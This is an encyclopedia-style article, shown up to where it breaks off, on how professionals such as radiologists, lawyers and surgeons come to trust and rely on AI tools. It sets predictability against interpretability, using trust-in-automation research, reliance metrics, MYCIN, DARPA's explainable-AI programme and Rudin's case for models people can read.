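# Trust in AI among professional users: predictability, interpretability and professional norms

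## What trust, reliance and professional norms mean

Researchers on trust in AI among professional users study when these users act on the output of an AI tool, and when they ought to. Professional users are people such as doctors, lawyers, auditors and engineers who use AI tools in work for which they answer to clients, patients, a court, a regulator or a professional body. The field took most of its vocabulary from two older ones, human-factors engineering and organisational psychology, and some of it fits software awkwardly. Human-factors researchers study how pilots and plant operators use automation, while organisational psychologists study trust between colleagues, managers and firms.

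Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and finds nothing of concern. Her software then outlines a faint spot in the right lung and labels it a probable nodule. She can send the patient for a CT scan, which costs money, adds radiation and may well show nothing, or she can sign the report as normal. She does not know whether the software is right about this X-ray. A mistake either way could harm the patient, and she is responsible for the report.

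### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output. The radiologist relies on the software if she orders the scan because of the outline, whatever she feels about the product. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, and Lee and See equate it with what the automation can actually do.

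*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) offers a rival definition from the study of organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last condition matters for professionals because someone who verifies every output is hardly vulnerable to the tool. Mayer and colleagues accept that people can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. By the same reasoning, a law firm could have its associates use a research tool that none of them trusts, provided somebody opens every case the tool cites.

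The two definitions can be reconciled. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, treat the attitude as one input to the willingness. A person decides by weighing how well things might go with the AI against how well they might go without it. A driver can sincerely praise her navigation system and still stay on her usual route. If "trust" refers only to the attitude, as it does for Lee and See, we can say without contradiction that she trusts the system but does not rely on it.

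Professional norms are the duties and standards of an occupation, such as competence, candour, confidentiality and personal responsibility for signed work. They also bring in the relationship between the professional and the people she serves. Lee and See cite research showing that people trust engineers more because of the education and regulation behind the role than because of any particular engineer's ability. A patient who has never met the radiologist trusts her for much the same reason. Unlike a consumer who asks a chatbot for a recipe, a radiologist who relies on software extends her patients' trust to a product that holds no licence and that no professional body can discipline.

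### Three bases of trust

Lee and See sort the information that could justify the radiologist's trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The radiologist might ask how often the software is right on films like this one, what in the image produced the outline, and whether the manufacturer designed it for patients like hers.

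Mayer and colleagues also name three factors, but theirs describe people. Ability is skill within a particular domain, integrity is adherence to principles the trusting person finds acceptable, and benevolence is goodwill towards that person, apart from any profit motive. Lee and See pair each factor with one of their own bases, and each pair roughly corresponds to a concern of professional users.

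| Basis in Lee and See | Factor in Mayer and colleagues | Nearest concern of a professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Predictability: how well the user can foresee on which cases the tool will succeed or fail |
| Process | Integrity | Interpretability: how far a person can understand why the system gave its output |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Professional norms: whether using the tool fits the duties of the occupation |

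The top row is looser than it seems, because accuracy and predictability are different things. A tool that errs on five films in a hundred, with no pattern to the errors, is accurate, but nobody can foresee where it will fail. A tool that misses every nodule behind the heart may have a worse score but be easier to use well. Lee and See list predictability under performance, but when they classify earlier studies, they put one author's "predictability" under process. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability does not amount to trust, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and staff respond by keeping bad news to themselves. That argument has less force against reliance, because a radiologist who knows the software misses nodules behind the heart can look there herself instead of trusting it.

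Integrity is also distinct from interpretability. A lawyer might fully understand that a contract-review tool ranks clauses by how often other firms accept them, but reject that principle for a client with unusual interests.

Professional norms fall into two rows. Loyalty to a client resembles benevolence, but candour and confidentiality are principles, which puts them closer to integrity. Lee and See likewise place confidentiality under process. A deeper difficulty is that Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to a trustee whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, only those its designers built into it, so for a professional the question of goodwill is largely about the vendor.

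The order in which people receive these kinds of information also affects trust. Trust between people often begins with observed performance and ends in faith. Lee and See note that trust in automation can develop in the reverse order, because a new user may have a clear statement of what the system is for but no record of how it performs. For example, a hospital department is in this position in the first week of a new contract.

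### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a user's trust in a tool and what the tool can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the tool's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply trust tracks differences in capability, so a radiologist who trusts a mediocre product about as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and conditions. For example, the radiologist might have good reason to trust the software on standing films from the outpatient clinic but distrust it on films taken at the bedside.

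Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for errors of behaviour in 1997. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

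Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose ten films in a thousand show a cancer, and the software flags all ten along with a tenth of the 990 healthy ones. Of the 109 flags, 99 are false, so the radiologist may start ignoring flags even though the software has missed no cancers. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate a task without properly considering the effect on the people who remain responsible. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

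Studies of AI advice usually apply similar ideas to single decisions. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system failed to flag. Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Wisniewski and colleagues show that a person can judge a system's capability accurately and still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own ability.

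### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", and measure reliance by recording what people do. The two measures are related, though not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, and accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

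Behaviour can change while stated trust stays nearly the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 crowd workers, not professionals, to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Workers who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in 29.6 per cent of cases without highlights and 38.9 per cent with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them.

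Stated trust and actual reliance can differ partly because questionnaires measure attitudes to a tool in general, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case. A radiologist can think highly of the software and still be sure it is wrong about a particular rib. Lee and See note that workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people act on their attitudes. They cite an experiment in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated ones. Professionals may also be required by an employer to use a tool they distrust, or be prevented by a duty of independent judgement from deferring to a tool they admire. Models of technology acceptance that predict uptake from stated attitudes have the same problem.

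### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often a person agrees with an AI reveals little, since she might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record a first decision, then show the advice, then record a final decision. They set aside every case in which the first decision and the advice already agree, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI. Two rates describe the rest:

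- The switching rate (their term is "relative AI reliance") takes the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which she changed to the correct answer.
- The resistance rate ("relative self-reliance") takes the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which she kept her correct answer.

A low switching rate means under-reliance, and a low resistance rate means over-reliance. An invented example shows why both rates are needed. A radiologist and her software disagree on 60 films. The software is right on 40 of them, and she is right on the other 20. Her hospital then installs a new display that presents the same advice more persuasively.

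| | Old display | New display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (of 40) | 28 (0.70) | 34 (0.85) | +6 |
| Resists wrong advice (of 20) | 9 (0.45) | 6 (0.30) | −3 |
| Correct final decisions (of 60) | 37 (62%) | 40 (67%) | +3 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 11 (55%) | 14 (70%) | +3 |

Accuracy and over-reliance have both risen. The two rates each changed by 0.15, in opposite directions, and accuracy improved only because the software was right on twice as many films as it got wrong. If those proportions were reversed, the same display would gain three correct decisions and lose six. Judged only by accuracy, the new display would look like a success in a hospital with the first mix of films and a failure in one with the second, even though the radiologists behaved identically in both.

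The radiologist has also not become any better at telling good advice from bad. Under the old display she accepted 70 per cent of correct suggestions and 55 per cent of wrong ones. Under the new one she accepts more of both, 85 and 70 per cent, so the gap is still 15 points. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical footing, and they separate how often a person follows advice from how well she can distinguish the cases. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard, that the person and the AI together must outperform each of them alone. The radiologist does not meet it, because she would have got the same 40 of the 60 right by accepting every suggestion.

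For a professional, the three lost decisions may matter more than the six gained, because she had read those three films correctly before she saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues hold that such an error differs ethically from one the person would have made anyway, and a patient's lawyer might well agree.

Experiments have found the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher switching rate than explanations that pointed to influential features, and a lower resistance rate than no explanation. A combined score can hide the problem. In the two comparisons of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them,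 which is not a reliable difference.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the rates of Schemmer and colleagues. Ten others measured only whether the final decision matched correct advice and differed from wrong advice, so they counted reliance as appropriate even when the advice had not changed the decision. The remaining two measured how much the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

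The experiments in their review also differ greatly from professional work. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Most of the measures assume a known right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, which fits assessing a nodule better than assessing a draft contract. The two rates also require users to make a decision before seeing the AI's output, which a radiologist can't do if the screen shows the AI's outline from the start.

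### Four views of what should justify reliance

Some hold that a professional should rely on a tool when its record on similar cases lets her predict where it will succeed and where it will fail. Others hold that she also needs to see the reasons for an output and judge them herself. A third view starts from the duties of her occupation, and holds that she should rely on a tool only where doing so is compatible with competence, candour, confidentiality and personal responsibility. The most sceptical view is that trust is the wrong goal, and that she should act only on output that she or someone else has checked.

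## The view that trust comes from predictable performance

Doctors act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry of the assay. They know how often a test misses the disease, how often it raises a false alarm and what can spoil a sample. Some people think professionals should treat AI tools the same way. A radiologist owes her patient a correct report. If she knows that her software is unreliable on bedside films, she can read those herself and accept its output on the rest. On this view, an explanation of how the software works would not change what she does. A performance record also helps her answer for her work, because a hospital, a court or another radiologist can inspect the record and repeat the tests, whereas they can't inspect her sense that an explanation was convincing.

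### From couples to milk pumps

The idea has roots in research on romantic relationships. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that trust between partners develops in three stages. At first it rests on predictability: one partner behaves consistently enough for the other to know what to expect. Trust then comes to rest on a judgment that the partner is a dependable person, rather than on particular acts. The last stage is faith, a confidence that goes beyond the evidence to situations the couple has never faced.

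Muir applied these stages to machines in work published in 1987 and 1994. An operator would first learn to predict what a machine does in a given situation, then come to rely on the machine as a whole, and finally have faith that it will cope with conditions she has never seen it handle. For a professional, predictability is the safest of the three, since faith by definition goes beyond what the machine has been observed to do.

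Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory on engineering students who ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and describes how it works. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as output, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand, but can either set the pump's flow rate manually or leave it to an automatic controller.

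The experimenters then introduced faults. The pump delivered the requested flow exactly, missed it by a constant proportion or missed it at random. The flow-rate display was accurate, had a constant error or had a random error, so there were nine versions of the plant. In the rebuilt version, the constant error was 10 per cent, and the pump's random error had a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the requested flow.

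Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in a plant's automated pump depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators let the automation run when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it.

Trust depended on how predictable a fault was as well as on its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers a tenth too much by setting it lower, but she can't do this with a pump that errs at random. Lee and See also cite research by Riley in which people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

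The theory of stages has held up less well. In the original experiment, faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 Japanese students, excluding from the analysis three who let the plant crash, and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, but faults in the pump itself made no reliable difference overall. The students also left the pump on automatic for about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent in the original experiment. The evidence that unpredictable faults are especially damaging to trust comes from small groups of students and does not fully replicate. But the case for relying on predictable tools does not depend on the order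 in which trust develops.

Evidence from people at work is mixed. In a 2018 study, Balfe and colleagues observed experienced rail signallers. Jieun Lee notes that predictability was one of the important factors in the signallers' trust, but that their understanding of the automation mattered most.

### How trust recovers, and why self-confidence matters

John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, worked with Moray on a similar plant in which two pumps and a heater could each run automatically or by hand. His dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments. A fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the effect as roughly exponential, largest at first and then diminishing. Trust recovered after a temporary fault, though not always fully. When a fault persisted, trust fell until operators understood the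 fault and learned to work around it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) concludes more generally from this research that failures change trust much more than successes do.

Trust may fail to recover fully because an operator who has switched to manual control cannot see how well the automatic controller would have performed. Similarly, a radiologist who turned off her software after it performed badly for a week could not see that the vendor had since fixed it. If the software keeps running in the background, she can compare its output with her own reports and decide when to use it again.

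Operators who were highly confident in their own skill and had little trust in the controller tended to work by hand, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the controller. John Lee's model, which combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias and tracked them over time, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. So a radiologist who knows that the software misses one nodule in ten on bedside films also needs to know how many she would miss herself.

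### The argument from medicine

The plant experiments show what leads people to trust automation, but not whether they should. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors can be justified in relying on systems nobody can explain, provided careful tests have shown that the systems are accurate.

Critics of opaque medical AI often expect experts to justify a recommendation by citing causes, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear a load. London replies that engineers can do this because they understand the relevant causes comparatively well, whereas medical knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Randomised trials can show that a treatment works even when no one knows why.

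London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because those who took the supplements had more cancer and higher mortality than the control group. Doctors' judgements can be opaque too, for example when they estimate how a patient's age and other illnesses will affect a treatment. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate systems puts patients at risk with no assurance of a benefit.

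London would limit even an accurate AI system to the specific decisions for which testing has shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. He discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. The prediction was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model that doctors could read and correct. London would instead establish what the network can accurately predict and use it only for that.

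The analogy with drugs supports relying on a tool whose workings are poorly understood, but it doesn't show that the tool is predictable. A trial of aspirin measures its average effect on a group, and a doctor may reasonably prescribe it without knowing which patients it will help. A radiologist who can choose which outputs to check would benefit greatly from knowing where errors are likely.

### Why average accuracy is not predictability

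Suppose two tools each read 100 films and get 10 wrong. Tool A errs only on bedside films, of which there are 20, while Tool B's errors are scattered at random. A radiologist has time to check 20 films, and she corrects every error in the films she checks. With Tool A, she checks the bedside films and ends up with 100 correct reports. With Tool B, she can expect to find only two of the ten errors, which leaves about 92 correct reports. She would have to check all 100 films to be sure of matching the result with Tool A.

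Tool A would still be the better choice if it got 14 of the bedside films wrong instead of 10. Its accuracy would drop to 86 per cent, but the radiologist would finish with 100 correct reports after the same 20 checks. This works only if she can recognise the risky films before she knows the correct reading. She can see that a film comes from the bedside, but a warning that the tool fails on "films with subtle nodules" would be little use because she would have to find the nodules first.

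The radiologist needs what Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call a mental model of the AI's reliability. In its simplest form, this is a function *m*: *x* → {T, F} that maps each input *x* to a judgement of whether to trust the AI on it. The AI's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong, and a perfect mental model would match this boundary. *Beyond Accuracy*, another 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, found that crowd workers made better use of an AI when its error boundary was simple and its errors were consistent.

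People can learn about a tool's errors by seeing how its predictions turn out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of feedback with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 lay participants. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They made ten scored estimates alone, then revised each one after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw bar charts of the factors that influenced the AI, some learned after each revision what the couple had decided, and others received both or neither.

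The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's prediction)

Someone who moves from 40 to 60 per cent when the AI predicts 80 per cent scores 0.5. Learning the outcomes raised this score by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by about half as much or less, and in the second experiment their effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ahn and colleagues found that either kind of information had only modest effects on the accuracy of participants' estimates.

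The result suggests that performance increases people's reliance on an AI more than explanation does, at least among lay participants. It does not show that they learned when to rely on it. Users who see ten outcomes may learn that a tool is usually right, but they learn little about the kinds of cases in which it fails. Professionals may also wait a long time for feedback. The radiologist soon finds out if a CT scan shows no nodule, but she may never hear about a nodule that she and the software both missed.

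These experiments used models that gave a single prediction for each case, and they predate the spread of large language models. More recently, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with language-model agents. A team could mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own. The agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether the team muted it, and teams also muted more on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. However, the teams made 73 per cent of their muting decisions later than was optimal, when the agent might already have lost them points. Trivia players see the right answer within seconds, so professionals who have to learn a tool's weaknesses from experience are likely to be slower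 still.

### When the cases or the tool change

Tests measure a tool's performance on past cases, which may not predict its performance on the next case a professional has to decide. A hospital may start to serve an older population or buy a new X-ray machine, and the vendor may change the model. Even a more accurate version can lead to more wrong reports. Suppose a new version of Tool A makes only five errors in 100 films, none of them on bedside films. The tool's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, but the radiologist, who still checks only the bedside films, misses all five errors and goes from 100 correct reports to 95.

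Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that an update can make an AI more accurate but reduce the accuracy of the person and the AI together. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. For Tool A, this is 85 out of 90, or 94 per cent. They propose that developers penalise new errors when retraining a model, which may mean giving up some accuracy to preserve what users have learned.

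A good record can also make changes in performance harder to notice. Studies by Muir and Moray and by John Lee found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. A radiologist who has seen the software perform well for a year may therefore be slow to notice that an update has made it worse.

Defenders of predictability reply that hospitals should keep the record up to date. A hospital can test a tool on its own films before anyone relies on it, check a sample of its output afterwards, and require the vendor to give notice of updates and say which kinds of cases they affect. London similarly wants developers to test systems on varied data and look for the conditions under which accuracy breaks down. He also calls for trials against standard care before a system enters practice and regular audits afterwards.

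Such testing requires many cases. If a tool makes no errors on 100 randomly chosen local films, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 per cent. If 20 of those films were taken at the bedside, the limit for bedside films is about 14 per cent. A large hospital can collect more films within weeks, but a small practice may not have enough before the next update.

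The reply is most convincing for tools that do one narrow task. A lawyer might use a general-purpose language model to summarise a judgment and draft a contract, and the model may answer differently when she rewords a question. She could track its performance on each kind of task, but for an unusual request she would have no relevant record and would need some other reason to rely on the answer.

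## The view that professionals need to see the reasons

Supporters of interpretability think professionals need to see the reasons for an AI tool's answer even when the tool has a good record, because an accuracy figure describes a group of cases and a professional is responsible for each one. When a tool has no relevant record, a lawyer can still read the argument behind its answer and decide whether it holds.

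A professional who can see a model's reasons can catch a bad one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, a label for the type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for sicker patients, so the word helps predict illness but shows nothing about the lungs. Such a network could perform well at one hospital and badly at another that uses its machines differently. A radiologist who knew the network was responding to the label could discount its output on the first portable X-ray, without waiting for errors to accumulate.

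Reasons also help a professional combine a tool's advice with facts the tool lacks. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, though many may not know this. A doctor has the same difficulty if a tool rates a patient's risk of stroke as moderate and she knows that two of his siblings had strokes when young. She should raise the estimate if the tool has not counted family history, but if it has, she would be counting it twice.

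Finally, she may have to justify the decision to someone else. If she tells a patient that the tool is right for 90 per cent of people like him, he may reasonably ask why she thinks he is not in the other 10 per cent.

### MYCIN and what doctors asked for

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists, so they could easily display their reasons. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, advised doctors on treating serious infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of MYCIN's rules: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

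When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the reason for it. In one consultation, the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY showed that MYCIN needed the family to identify the organism.

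The doctor then typed HOW to ask where particular facts came from. The fact about oxygen came from rule 27, which assigned a weight of 0.8 to it and 0.2 to the possibility that the organism lived without oxygen. When she asked about the Gram stain, the reply was "You said so", followed by the number of the question she had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it stored its goals in a tree, along with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence. The program printed the rules it had actually used, so a doctor who disagreed with its conclusion could find the step she disputed. But the rules left out the medical knowledge behind them. A doctor could see that MYCIN connected infections caught outside hospital with a family of bacteria, but not why. Clancey later argued in *The Epistemology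 of a Rule-Based Expert System* that only a deeper account of disease could support such rules.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 doctors to rate possible features of a computer consultant from −2 to +2, where a positive score meant that the feature was important. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest of the 15 features, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. The doctors did care about accuracy, but this item asked whether a program should *never* err. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, but would reject one that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate.

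The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion. All the doctors worked near Stanford, 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, and 46 per cent of the whole group had no experience with computers. Most were describing what they would want from programs they had never used. A preference for explanations also does not show that explanations improve decisions. Researchers have since tested whether they do in experiments.

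### DARPA's programme

Models that learn from data later replaced hand-written rules because they performed better, but these models had no written rules to show users. In May 2017 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe its aim as AI that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended user was someone who depended on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst choosing which alerts to pursue.

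The programme set out six questions that such a user should be able to answer: why the system did what it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. The questions about success, failure and trust concern predictability, and a user might be able to answer them as well from a detailed performance record as from an explanation.

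Eleven teams worked on the technology. DARPA had three strategies in mind: designing neural networks that learn features people can recognise, training simpler models that people can follow, and experimenting with an opaque model from outside to build an approximate account of it. Gunning and Aha describe an apparent tension between accuracy and explainability, but the programme later produced some evidence that the two can go together. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that a technique based on explanation methods raised a network's accuracy at classifying photographs of birds from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent. The technique compared the evidence behind each classification with the evidence the network had used in training.

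### Five kinds of explanation in one case

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matches each common kind of explanation to a question. Feature attribution shows why a user got a result, a counterfactual shows how to get a different one, and similar examples show what else leads to the same result. Haag also distinguishes models designed to be understandable from methods that explain a model after training.

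Suppose a surgeon has a patient aged 80 with high blood glucose. An AI tool puts his risk of a serious complication at 30 per cent, and her hospital postpones non-urgent operations when the risk is above 20 per cent. If the tool were simple enough, she could read all of it:

| | Normal glucose | High glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 10% | 14% |
| 75 or over | 16% | 30% |

A doctor using a readable model can see at once, for example, that old age and high glucose are much worse together than either alone. Readable models can also be accurate. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

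Many tools use too many facts for anyone to read them like this. Feature attribution instead divides the output among the inputs. One popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It starts from a comparison, in this case a patient under 75 with normal glucose, whose risk is 10 per cent. The surgeon's patient has a risk of 30 per cent, so there are 20 percentage points to explain. The method changes one fact at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results:

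| | Points added by age | Points added by glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Change age first (10 → 16 → 30) | 6 | 14 |
| Change glucose first (10 → 14 → 30) | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 11 | 9 |

The surgeon sees "age +11, glucose +9". These figures add up to 20, but they don't show how the two facts interact. She might think that bringing the patient's glucose down to normal would lower the tool's estimate by 9 points, but the estimate would fall by 14, from 30 to 16 per cent. The figures also don't show that treating his glucose would make the operation safer. The tool may have learned only that people with high glucose are often ill in other ways. Cinà and colleagues note that such techniques describe how a model behaves, which reveals causes only if the model itself is causal. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software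 often has to approximate.

A tool can also show the surgeon similar past patients and what happened to them. As part of DARPA's programme, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built such a system for detecting collapsed lungs. It displayed the new X-ray beside examples, with and without the condition, that illustrated what the algorithm had learned. Turek reports that radiologists in a user study were better at predicting the algorithm's output than at identifying the condition. That would help a professional anticipate a tool's output, but she would still need to judge whether it was right.

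A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the result. If the surgeon's patient had had normal glucose, his estimated risk would have been 16 per cent and the hospital would have allowed the operation. The same would be true if he had been under 75, but the surgeon can't change his age. Rudin gives the example of a lender who tells an applicant that he would have qualified for a loan if he had $1,000 less debt. She objects that a counterfactual does not help anyone weigh facts outside the data. A loan officer who knows that the applicant is about to lose his job would not learn from it how much that should matter.

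Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, in what is known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A model advising the surgeon might write that the operation is not urgent and the patient's glucose should come down within days, so she should wait. She could check each step against his records. But even if every step is sound, something other than those steps may have produced the answer.

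### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Developers can use attributions, counterfactuals or examples to explain a model that nobody can read. Rudin thinks this is a mistake in high-stakes decisions, and that developers should build models people can read instead. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a professional who cannot read the model has no easy way to know which ones.

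An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, might use race and reproduce most of its predictions. A defendant who relied on that explanation would conclude that his race was the reason for his score, even though the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted its own model, which included race, to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

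Rudin says there is often little difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. Many people accept opaque models because they assume that readable ones are less accurate. Rudin describes a readable model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

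Readable models can also help developers find problems in their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by studying the results, correcting the data and trying again. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of readable ones.

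The argument is most persuasive for tools that score people on a limited set of recorded facts. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. For open-ended work such as drafting a contract, no short list of rules could replace a language model.

### The "false hope" reply

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, share Rudin's doubts about current explanation methods and call it a "false hope" that these methods will achieve their goals in decisions about individual patients. Instead of Rudin's remedy, they prefer rigorous testing, as London does, and they caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical AI.

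Their objection is easiest to see with heat maps, which apply feature attribution to images by colouring the areas that most influenced the output. If a heat map highlights part of the right lung, the radiologist knows that this area influenced the output, but not what in it mattered. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same dog photograph, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", that look almost the same.

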